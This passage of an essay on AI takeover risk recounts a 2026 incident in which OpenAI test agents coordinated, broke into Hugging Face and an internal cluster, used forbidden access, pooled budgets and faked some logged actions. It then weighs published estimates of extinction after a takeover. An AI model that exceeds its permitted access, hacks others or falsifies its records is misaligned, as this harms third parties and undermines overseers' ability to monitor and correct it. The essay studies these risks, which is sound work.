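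This is a modest real example of instrumental convergence. The agents pursued control of more machines because it seemed useful for passing a test, even though they had no evident interest in power for its own sake. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* offers a similar explanation of why a model might take extra compute inside an AI company: developers reward models for convincing them that a problem has been solved, and models given very hard problems often cheat.

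### Whose machines the agents used

The models ran on OpenAI's infrastructure. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents used outside machines to relay requests, store files and run commands. They worked partly from a customer's workspace at Modal, which rents out computing power. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints part of Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 of the attackers' actions over four and a half days.

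Within 13 hours of first running a command in Hugging Face's systems, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that a company manages together. They could start their own programs and change how some of the machines worked.

But access to a machine may not provide enough compute to run a large model. Sending a command to a server takes almost no computing power, and the model that decides what to send can run somewhere else. The agents therefore gained extensive access to machines but remained just as dependent on OpenAI's chips. Anthropic's Mythos model also escaped a test environment in 2026 by exploiting real security flaws, and that incident didn't involve copying its weights either.

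OpenAI had given each agent a budget, which did limit individual agents. The agent that started the message board handed its research to another agent that had the same exercise and a much larger budget left. Others recruited participants for experiments that would probably ruin the participants' own chances of passing, choosing agents that had almost used up their budgets. By pooling their work, the agents achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent could not have done alone. A cap on the compute of each copy of an AI is therefore a weak limit if the copies can work together.

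### How people found and stopped them

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI took a compromised system offline after the agents' activity made it crash |
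| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many of the agents suddenly stopped running |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and stopped the tests |
| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI shut down the research model and others in its family |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. Hugging Face locked the agents out a week before OpenAI stopped the tests. OpenAI had the power to switch off the models but didn't act sooner because it didn't know that they were attacking anyone.

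Luck may have helped too. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably ended their runs, but they don't know what. The attack had already weakened a lot by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

The defenders also needed compute. Hugging Face had first noticed the attack with the help of AI and wanted to use AI to analyse the attackers' actions. The commercial models it tried refused because the material looked like hacking, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. Wijk and colleagues later used about $400,000 worth of AI services in six days to study the records. People with plenty of chips can examine an attack far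 faster than by hand, although the investigators warned that their AI assistants made mistakes and might have misled them.

The incident closest to a seizure of compute happened inside OpenAI on 19 July, when agents from a different unreleased model gained administrator control of a cluster in the company's cloud. This set off the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Its staff were still able to take back control. Early the next day, they ended six programs and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, then began rebuilding the cluster.

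That might be harder with an AI that faked its records, as Karnofsky imagined. In at least 96 of the records Wijk and colleagues studied, agents had faked some of their recorded actions. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

### What this means for the physical limits

The agents didn't have to build power plants, chip factories or robots, because people were already running them. AI's physical needs therefore did nothing to prevent a serious attack, and an AI can do a lot of damage long before it is self-sufficient.

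Yet those same needs gave people a way to end the incident. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the tests and shut down the models, and nobody had to consider an electromagnetic pulse or a global Internet shutdown. The agents had no machines of their own to move to, and they would have had to get some before they could take over the world.

An AI that had copied itself to machines with many different owners would be much harder to stop. The OpenAI agents had the hacking skills to get into well-run companies. Qwen, a small model, copied itself onto badly defended machines in a laboratory. A model with both abilities would still need chips that nobody was watching closely, so its success would depend heavily on whether the few companies that own most AI chips noticed unauthorised programs.

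### Misbehaviour without catastrophe

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the actions of OpenAI's models as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. If "misaligned" covers any unintended goal, misaligned AI has clearly existed without causing doom. If each such system had even a 10% chance of destroying us, our chance of surviving 20 of them would be only about 12%. It is therefore not believable that misalignment in this broadest sense makes doom nearly certain, at least for systems at this level.

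The July attack is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence determined to take power. Someone who is 97% sure that such a system would kill everyone and someone who puts the chance at 30% would both have expected people to survive the attack, so the result gives neither of them much reason to change their mind.

The agents' behaviour is more informative about whether a capable system would try. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them took part. These agents could recognise a moral objection without acting on it, which weakens Thorstad's argument that an AI's other values may stop it from seizing power.

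This is limited evidence about the risk of an AI takeover, because breaking into a company to pass a test is far less serious than disempowering humanity, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be unusually persistent. Wijk and colleagues also didn't investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse.

Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. A warning helps only if people understand it. When OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its tests in early July, the leaders of its response hadn't realised that the agents were working together. A day later, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

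## Whether everyone would die if misaligned AIs took over

The attack on Hugging Face ended while people still controlled the machines, so it gave no evidence of what AI systems would do with people after a takeover. If AI systems seized effectively all power, the claim that extinction is nearly certain would depend on the last factor in the chain, the chance that a takeover kills everyone. People who agree that a takeover would be a disaster put that chance anywhere from about 25% to nearly 100%.

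### What an indifferent AI would do to the Earth

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people and every other conscious creature would kill them for their energy rather than leave them alone. By his recollection, burning everything that lives on a square metre of land would release about ten times the energy that land gets from sunlight in a day. The AI could use that energy to think faster and launch space probes sooner, so it could get to more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach.

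The Sun and the asteroids offer vastly more energy than living things do, but Soares points out that the AI wouldn't have to choose between them. It would use any source that yielded more energy than collecting it required. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze even if the AI had no use for anything on it.

By Soares's own figure, burning the biosphere would give the AI only as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same land, so it would probably gain very little. A completely indifferent AI would still burn the biosphere, but one with even a weak reason not to might leave it alone.

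Like MIRI, he thinks the AI would want to stop people from building a rival. Killing everyone seems easier to him than watching for secret AI projects forever. One commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person for much less than it costs to feed that person.

Other people hope that the sheer size of the Solar System will protect us. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, works out how much of the Sun's output the Earth receives. With *r* as the Earth's radius and *d* as its distance from the Sun, both in metres, the share is

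r² ÷ 4d² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose less than a billionth of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault wouldn't miss the money, but that doesn't mean he would hand it over. We couldn't count on buying the sunlight either, because a superintelligence could probably produce more with it than we could.

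Yudkowsky doubts that we would get a superintelligence content with less than all the sunlight. He argues that if an AI escaped into the woods and lived quietly off one solar panel, its developer would call it a failure and build another. A lazy superintelligence might also build a hard-working one to serve it. As evidence that developers already train for persistence, he cites a hacking exercise in which the target machine failed to start, so OpenAI's o1 model found a way to start it and got the answer. The exercise is good evidence that models will persist with a task, but much weaker evidence that they would seek unlimited energy.

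Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight depends on the AI not wanting to keep people alive. He accepts that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. He also calculates that 8 billion human bodies at 100 watts each use only 800 GW, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes much more energy than that, but an AI that wanted people alive could supply it.

### How industrial growth could kill people

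In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that rapid industrial growth is a more plausible danger than solar collectors around the Sun, because an AI could ruin the climate long before it had built anything so large.

Humanity uses about 20,000 GW from all sources, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Sunlight brings the Earth about 170 million GW. If AI-run industry started at humanity's current energy use and doubled it ten times, it would use about 20 million GW, or 12% as much as arrives from the Sun. By a rough calculation, that much extra heat would warm the surface by something like 10°C, even without any added greenhouse gases. After three more doublings, industry would release roughly as much heat as the Earth receives in sunlight.

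Ten doublings would take ten years if energy use doubled every year, or ten months if it doubled every month. The calculation applies to nuclear reactors, fuels and power beamed from space, but much less to solar panels on the ground, which mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

An AI that wanted to keep people alive could move the industries that produce the most heat into space, slow down, or put people in cooled shelters. Each option would require some sacrifice, and the disagreement over extinction is largely about whether an AI would make it.

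### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano thinks an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing us. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimates that keeping people alive would take well under one billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach.

Most of this cost is delay. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. This matters little to an AI that plans to spread across the universe. As a rough guide, if the galaxies it could reach slipped away steadily over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose it

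1 ÷ (10¹⁰ × 12) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹²

or about one part in 120 billion. A year's delay would lose one part in ten billion.

Saving people takes fewer resources than saving the Earth as we know it, although Greenblatt thinks even saving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. An AI with a very weak motive to save people might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which could take closer to a trillionth.

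An AI with a slight motive to keep people alive might still not do so. An impatient AI might mind a month's delay far more than this calculation suggests, although Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also care less about a takeover that took years. AI systems racing each other might be unable to risk any delay. Or an AI that mildly prefers to keep people alive might never get around to it, just as people and organisations often neglect easy tasks they care about only slightly.

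### Whether an AI would care even slightly

Christiano argues that caring a little is common. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects the preferences of AI systems to be messy too, with many ways for them to include a little care for the civilisation that created them. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care this much, but not a chance as low as 10%.

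Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page that accompanies their book, he and Yudkowsky argue that a model that behaves kindly 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% kind, because it may have other reasons for behaving that way. They also suspect that people's habit of caring slightly about almost everything is a quirk of our tribal ancestry.

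Even if an AI picked up a small preference for "free people getting what they want", Yudkowsky and Soares expect its other preferences to distort that preference. People who love nature might want to remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that liked people might want to edit them too. It might also grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. They also argue in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that being valued as curiosities or relics would probably be horrible.

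These examples make a good future look unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that everyone would die. In several of them, people survive in a world nobody would choose. Greenblatt would still count some of these outcomes as death, because his definition includes changing people against their will so drastically that they would consider it as bad as dying.

Whether everyone would die also depends on how the AI weighs people against everything else it wants. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each human death and gains 1,000 for each star it can use. Killing 8 billion people would be as bad for it as losing 8 million stars, so it would give up the Solar System to avoid killing them.

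But suppose this AI could reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each. A billionth of its resources would then be a whole galaxy, which it values more than 12,000 times as much as all the people on Earth. It would spare us only if that meant giving up less than about one part in 12 trillion of its resources. At the rate of loss calculated above, it would lose that much in a delay of about seven hours.

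An AI therefore might not spare humans even if doing so took only a small share of the universe's resources, because that share may be enormous in absolute terms. Greenblatt has in mind a different kind of caring, in which the AI respects people because they already exist. Many humans would refuse to wipe out an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy, however many stars it contained. We don't know which kind of caring, if either, training would produce.

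### Paying an AI to spare people

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if somebody else paid it to. Greenblatt mentions that aliens it meets later might do this, and Soares accepts that an AI might plausibly store people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

Greenblatt also mentions *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can't communicate each do something the other wants, because each predicts that the other will do the same. Matolcsi (2024) develops this idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, which proposes that if people build a superintelligence that shares their goals, their descendants should run many convincing simulations of societies about to build AGI. The simulators should then give ten real planets to each simulated AI that takes over and permanently commits itself not to harm people.

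A misaligned AI that took over our world would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the chance that it is. Sparing the Earth costs it one planet if our world is real and earns it ten if our world is simulated, so sparing us is worthwhile if

10p > 1 − p

This is true whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. The AI would have to commit before it became clever enough to tell whether the world was a simulation.

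Soares objects that our chance of success might be far too small. If success depended on 75 coin tosses all landing right, the odds would be about one in 4 × 10²², and the successful versions of humanity would barely have enough resources to buy a single star for the others. He also thinks the successful versions might not know what each AI wanted, and might prefer to use their planets for something else.

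Matolcsi doubts that our odds are nearly that bad. He thinks we should count all the ways history could have gone from 200 years ago, not just the ways it could go from today. The simulators wouldn't need to guess what an AI wanted, because the AI could use its planets as it liked, and a few willing people could provide all the resources needed. Matolcsi promises to contribute if he gets the chance.

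The proposal shows that an AI could have a selfish reason to spare people it didn't care about. But this works only if the AI reasons about simulations in the expected way and trusts strangers to keep a promise it can't check. The proposal also wouldn't fully protect people during the takeover. Matolcsi would cut the reward for each person the AI killed, but would still give it two planets if it left some people permanently alive and free.

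### How Greenblatt reaches 25%

Greenblatt has estimated how likely these possibilities are, but warns that he put little effort into his notes and that the subject is very speculative. He counts a takeover as causing extinction if it causes the death of every human within 300 years.

He thinks it is about 85% likely that an AI in control would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and that such a motive would be enough about 80% of the time:

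0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly 70%

There is also perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive, enough to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to it. That would overcome most of the reasons why slight motives fail, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%. The chance that something restrains the AI's industry then rises to about 72%, leaving a 28% chance that nothing does.

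Some AI systems might not want rapid growth, so Greenblatt lowers to 25% the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people. He puts the chance that it kills everyone at 15%, which happens to equal the chance that the AI has no motive to spare anyone. He then adds two other causes of extinction.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large fraction of people die |
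| AI that actively wants people dead | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion doesn't kill everyone |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects all the causes together to kill about 35% of people on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore

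0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half. This is an average over very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity would probably die.

The answer depends heavily on the 85% chance that AI systems would have a motive to keep people alive. The commenter with the example about stars puts the chance that an AI would have even a slight reason to spare us at 10% to 15% at most. That includes about 1% for preferences from training, 1% for trade with versions of humanity that solved alignment, and 5% to 10% for reasons involving aliens. Greenblatt agrees that AI systems with effectively all power and no such motive would kill everyone. So if the chance of a motive were 15% instead of 85%, industrial expansion alone would make extinction about 85% likely, or a little less if some AI systems didn't want to expand.

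Nobody has measured the chance that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill everyone, and Greenblatt's estimates have varied. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Together, these estimates imply about a 33% chance of extinction after a takeover. He later lowered the chance of killing more than 99% of people to 20%, which is below the 25% he gives in his notes for extinction alone.

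### Few deaths or almost no survivors

John Clark Levin thinks superintelligence will probably kill either a very small share of people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, and only 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and futures in which a tiny fraction of humanity survives in zoo-like conditions. These figures include futures without a takeover. If AIs do take over, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

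Levin's main argument is that people would resist desperately if they learned that an AI's industry was about to boil the oceans. They might defeat the AI early, but if they didn't, their resistance would give it a reason to exterminate them. He finds it hard to imagine an AI that cares enough about people to take power without bloodshed, but not enough to avoid killing billions as a side effect.

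He adds that societies can hold off a disaster until their defences fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until too many patients arrive, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He also compares this to aeroplane accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts would kill about half the passengers.

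The analogy is weaker for a whole species because people live in very different places, unlike passengers in the same crash. RAND's researchers found it very hard to describe a disaster that would reach everyone. An AI with enough robots could also confine people who resisted instead of killing them. Levin argues well against a future in which billions of people die passively while the rest carry on, but his argument that humans would go extinct is less convincing. His own 29% estimate includes outcomes in which some people survive.

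Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh pros and cons as carefully as Greenblatt assumes. He thinks that when today's models defy people, it is usually because they have lapsed into a confused or malicious persona. A superintelligence that did the same might kill everyone even if doing so was very damaging and risky for itself. If he is right, it is not very reassuring that an AI would need few resources to spare people.

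### How physical limits affect the number of deaths

An AI that still needed human workers would have to keep enough of them alive, and Greenblatt adds that killing fewer people might help the AI keep human allies for a while. Neither reason depends on the AI being kind or trading with aliens.

However, an AI with few chips and robots might have to kill more people to win. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of the population, because it would find it harder to secure power any other way. Even after it took over, the survivors might threaten it. Christiano similarly suggests that a weak AI might make deadly threats and carry them out to force people to back down. A very powerful AI could protect itself from people using less than a trillionth of its resources, so it would have less need to kill them.

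If many weak AI systems were acting independently, it would be more likely that one of them had something to gain from a pandemic, and failed takeovers could also kill many people. Greenblatt points out that precautions against such attacks could save lives even if they didn't prevent an eventual takeover.

Christiano thinks that if humanity died out after a takeover, the most likely cause would be powerful AI systems fighting each other. Growing a few days faster would hardly change the total resources the AIs could eventually have, but it might decide which of them wins. So an AI might seize farmland or ignore the heat from its factories, even if it would prefer to keep people alive. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

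Physical limits make Soares's expectation less likely. If growth depends on mines, factories and power plants that take months or years to build, it will be harder for one AI to quickly get far ahead of all the others. Several might then compete for years. Slower growth would give people more time before the Earth became uninhabitable, but it could also prolong the kind of conflict that Christiano considers most dangerous to people.

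### Alive but without control

Greenblatt's estimate implies a 75% chance that some people survive a takeover, but they would be disempowered unless they regained control. Some might live fairly normal lives. Others might live in shelters while machines dismantled the world outside, or exist only as software that an AI could alter or switch off.

Greenblatt doesn't think the difference between a 10% and a 90% chance of extinction should change most people's actions much, because a takeover would be terrible either way. Soares gives the question little attention because he cares mostly about what humanity could achieve across the universe. One commenter on his essay objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed. In the commenter's view, warning people that they will almost certainly die when that isn't true is like a climate activist claiming that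 a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone.

The probability of doom depends heavily on whether "doom" means that humans permanently lose control or that everyone dies. Suppose a misaligned AGI has a 90% chance of attempting a takeover and succeeding. If humans never regain control after a takeover, the chance of permanently losing control is also 90%. If Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover is right, the chance that everyone dies is 0.9 × 0.25, or about 23%.

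## What forecasters and surveys say about the conditional probability

The 90% in that calculation was only an illustration, because very few people publish an estimate of the conditional probability. Most published figures for AI risk are unconditional, so they combine the chance that anyone builds a misaligned AGI with the chance that it then causes doom. A low figure may come from someone who expects developers to align AGI but would expect doom if they failed.

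### Recovering the conditional probability

If a forecaster gives both numbers, we can divide one by the other:

P(doom | misaligned AGI) = P(doom from misaligned AGI) ÷ P(misaligned AGI)

The result can be very different from the headline figure. A blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, which is the product of five estimates:

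- a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents
- a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them
- a 30% chance that better alignment methods fail too
- a 40% chance that people don't shut the AI down after an early near miss
- an 80% chance that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone

A self-described optimist puts the overall chance of doom at 2.6%. The same person's estimates imply an 8.1% chance of a misaligned superintelligence (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3). Dividing 2.6% by 8.1% gives a 32% chance of doom if a superintelligence is misaligned.

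We can't do this division when a forecaster gives only a headline figure, such as a 10% chance of doom from misaligned AGI.

| Their chance that misaligned AGI is built | Implied chance of doom if it is |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10.5% | 95% |

The headline figure is therefore only a lower limit on the conditional one, and even 10% is compatible with near-certainty.

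### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the most closely examined step-by-step estimate. It concerns highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the value of power. Each premise assumes those above it in the table are true, and all of them must come true by 2070.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on shorter-term questions.

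| Premise | What it claims | Original report | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
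| Damage | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%. Multiplying only those further down the table gives the chance of catastrophe if the earlier premises are true.

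| Premises assumed true | Chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Feasibility | 8% |
| Feasibility and incentives | 10% |
| Everything down to difficulty | 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 25% |
| Everything down to damage | 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% |
| Everything down to disempowerment | 95% |

The same set of beliefs therefore implies a chance of doom anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on the condition. If "misaligned AGI" means just that someone has deployed a power-seeking system, the chance should fall between 25% and 38%. The 25% figure applies if we assume only that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones, so developers might still hold back. The 38% figure applies if misaligned systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage.

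Carlsmith gives reasons for expecting people to recover even then. He expects many smaller failures to warn people before a very large one, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on that scale. A trillion dollars in damage is also only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and falls far short of disempowering humanity. But he thinks the situation would already be dire, because a world that had let things go so far would have ignored many warnings.

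In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He didn't say in the update which premises had changed. Complete certainty about feasibility and incentives would raise the total only to 9.9%, so he must have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, unless he was adding routes to catastrophe outside the chain of premises. If the chance that all the premises up to and including difficulty hold stayed at about 21% and the total rose to 10%, the chance of catastrophe given those premises would have risen from 25% to 48%.

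The catastrophe premise is that permanent disempowerment would destroy most of the value of humanity's future, which is partly an ethical judgment rather than a forecast of whether people die. Permanent disempowerment already counts as doom, so we can leave that premise out. Doing so raises Carlsmith's 25% and 38% to 26% and 40%. It has a much larger effect on the superforecasters' estimates, because they gave the premise a probability of only 40%.

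### What the reviewers answered

A dozen people reviewed Carlsmith's report, and most gave their own probabilities for each premise. The reviewers included Aschenbrenner and Thorstad, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, and the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace. The last two columns below leave out the catastrophe premise.

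| Forecaster | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | Disempowerment, given everything down to difficulty | Disempowerment, given everything down to damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 65% | 86% | 95% |
| Wallace | 2% | 71% | 75% |
| Nanda | 9% | 40% | 64% |
| Levinstein | 12% | 40% | 50% |
| Original report | 5% | 26% | 40% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 20% | 50% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 15% | 30% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 13% | 20% |
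| Anonymous reviewer | 2% | 9% | 90% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 1.3% | 5% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.15% | 0.5% |

Wallace's overall figure of 2% is lower than Carlsmith's, mostly because he gives only a 10% chance that such systems will be feasible by 2070. His conditional figure is almost three times as high as Carlsmith's, so quoting the 2% as evidence that people could handle a misaligned AGI would misrepresent his view.

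The anonymous reviewer's estimate rises from 9% to 90% if we assume the damage has happened. This person expects warnings and corrections to prevent very large failures, but has little hope if they fail to. Soares's estimate, the 95% mentioned earlier, is close to Kokotajlo's.

Physical limits bear most directly on the disempowerment premise, for which estimates range from 0.5% to 95%. Aschenbrenner thinks people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily, partly because they control compute, unless AI improves extremely fast or many systems deceive people together for a long time. Levinstein wanted more attention to the advantages humans may have apart from intelligence. Kokotajlo doubts that civilisation would respond adequately, and thinks there are many ways people could get no useful warning. None of them estimates the effect of electricity, chips or robots separately.

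The superforecasters' estimates also vary with the question. Their answers for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked for the overall probability directly. Good Judgment also asked them how likely an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, and they said 6%. That estimate is conditional on AGI, not on misaligned AGI. If they thought one AGI future in three would involve serious misalignment, their 6% would imply 18% for those futures.

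Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat after seeing these answers, but didn't move far towards them, because the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him and their track record is weaker evidence of accuracy about events many decades away. That seems reasonable, though no one else in the table has a track record on such distant events either.

### Christiano's overlapping probabilities

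In 2023 Christiano published probabilities for several different outcomes, which people often quote as if they were interchangeable. He gave 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future in some way within the same ten years. He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

These events overlap, so we can't add their probabilities or treat them as successive steps. The 22% includes takeovers that most people survive. The 20% includes mass deaths without a takeover. The 46% includes other ways to ruin the future, such as people misusing their new technology.

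Christiano's 22% chance of takeover combines a 15% chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build and a 7% chance of a later takeover by even smarter systems that those AI systems build. He also gave an 11% chance to a takeover in which most people die within ten years. Dividing 11% by 22% gives about a 50% chance that a takeover kills most people. The true figure might be slightly higher, because some deaths could come after the ten years.

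Christiano's estimates don't give the chance of a takeover if AGI is misaligned, because he didn't say how likely misalignment was. His 22% estimate for takeover would imply a 73% chance given misalignment if he thought misalignment was 30% likely, but only 24% if he thought it was 90% likely.

He did give a different conditional estimate in the discussion below his post. He thought AI systems that humans build would have about a 50% chance of taking over if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with the 15% he actually expected. This estimate isn't conditional on misalignment, since AI might turn out aligned without much effort.

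Christiano warned that his numbers changed from day to day and should be read as having about half a significant figure. They also date from 2023. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That suggests more concern about the near future, but it doesn't replace any of the earlier numbers.

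### What AI researchers say

The newest large survey of researchers is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied.

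The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 survey. Across three versions of the question in the newer survey, 51% of researchers put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

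The question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so it comes close to "doom" as used here. But it has no time limit, and it covers any disaster that AI causes, including deliberate misuse by people. The researchers also didn't say how likely they thought misaligned AGI was. So we can't work out the conditional probability from their answers.

Someone who gives a typical survey answer for the overall risk of doom, but thinks doom is nearly certain if AGI is misaligned, would have to think that people are unlikely to build a misaligned AGI. That view is possible, but 46% of the researchers said that a powerful AI with badly set goals was a matter of substantial or extreme concern for the next thirty years.

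Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Before the discussion at a public Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend.

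Language models give almost the same estimate as the researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Making the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. The agreement isn't independent support for the 10%, because the models were trained on human writing, which includes plenty of discussion of these surveys.

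Some surveys use a much lower bar for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts from late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, which is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, or a loss of $100 billion, which is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

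### Estimates from people inside the AI companies

Individual researchers at AI companies have given higher figures, often with conditions that disappear when other people repeat them.

| Person | Estimate | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10%, extinction | Ten years | None stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10%, extinction | None stated | None stated |
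| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50%, extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Hubinger's figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), and Nanda's from SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The other two come from the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which describe the one from Williams as a press report.

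Even the 70% falls well short of near-certainty, but it isn't conditional on misalignment. Williams may think AI would probably be misaligned without regulation, in which case his estimate of doom given misalignment would be higher than 70%. These are also the people most willing to speak publicly. Nanda and Irving gave their figures in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, which admits its sample over-represents safety staff.

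### The forecasting panels

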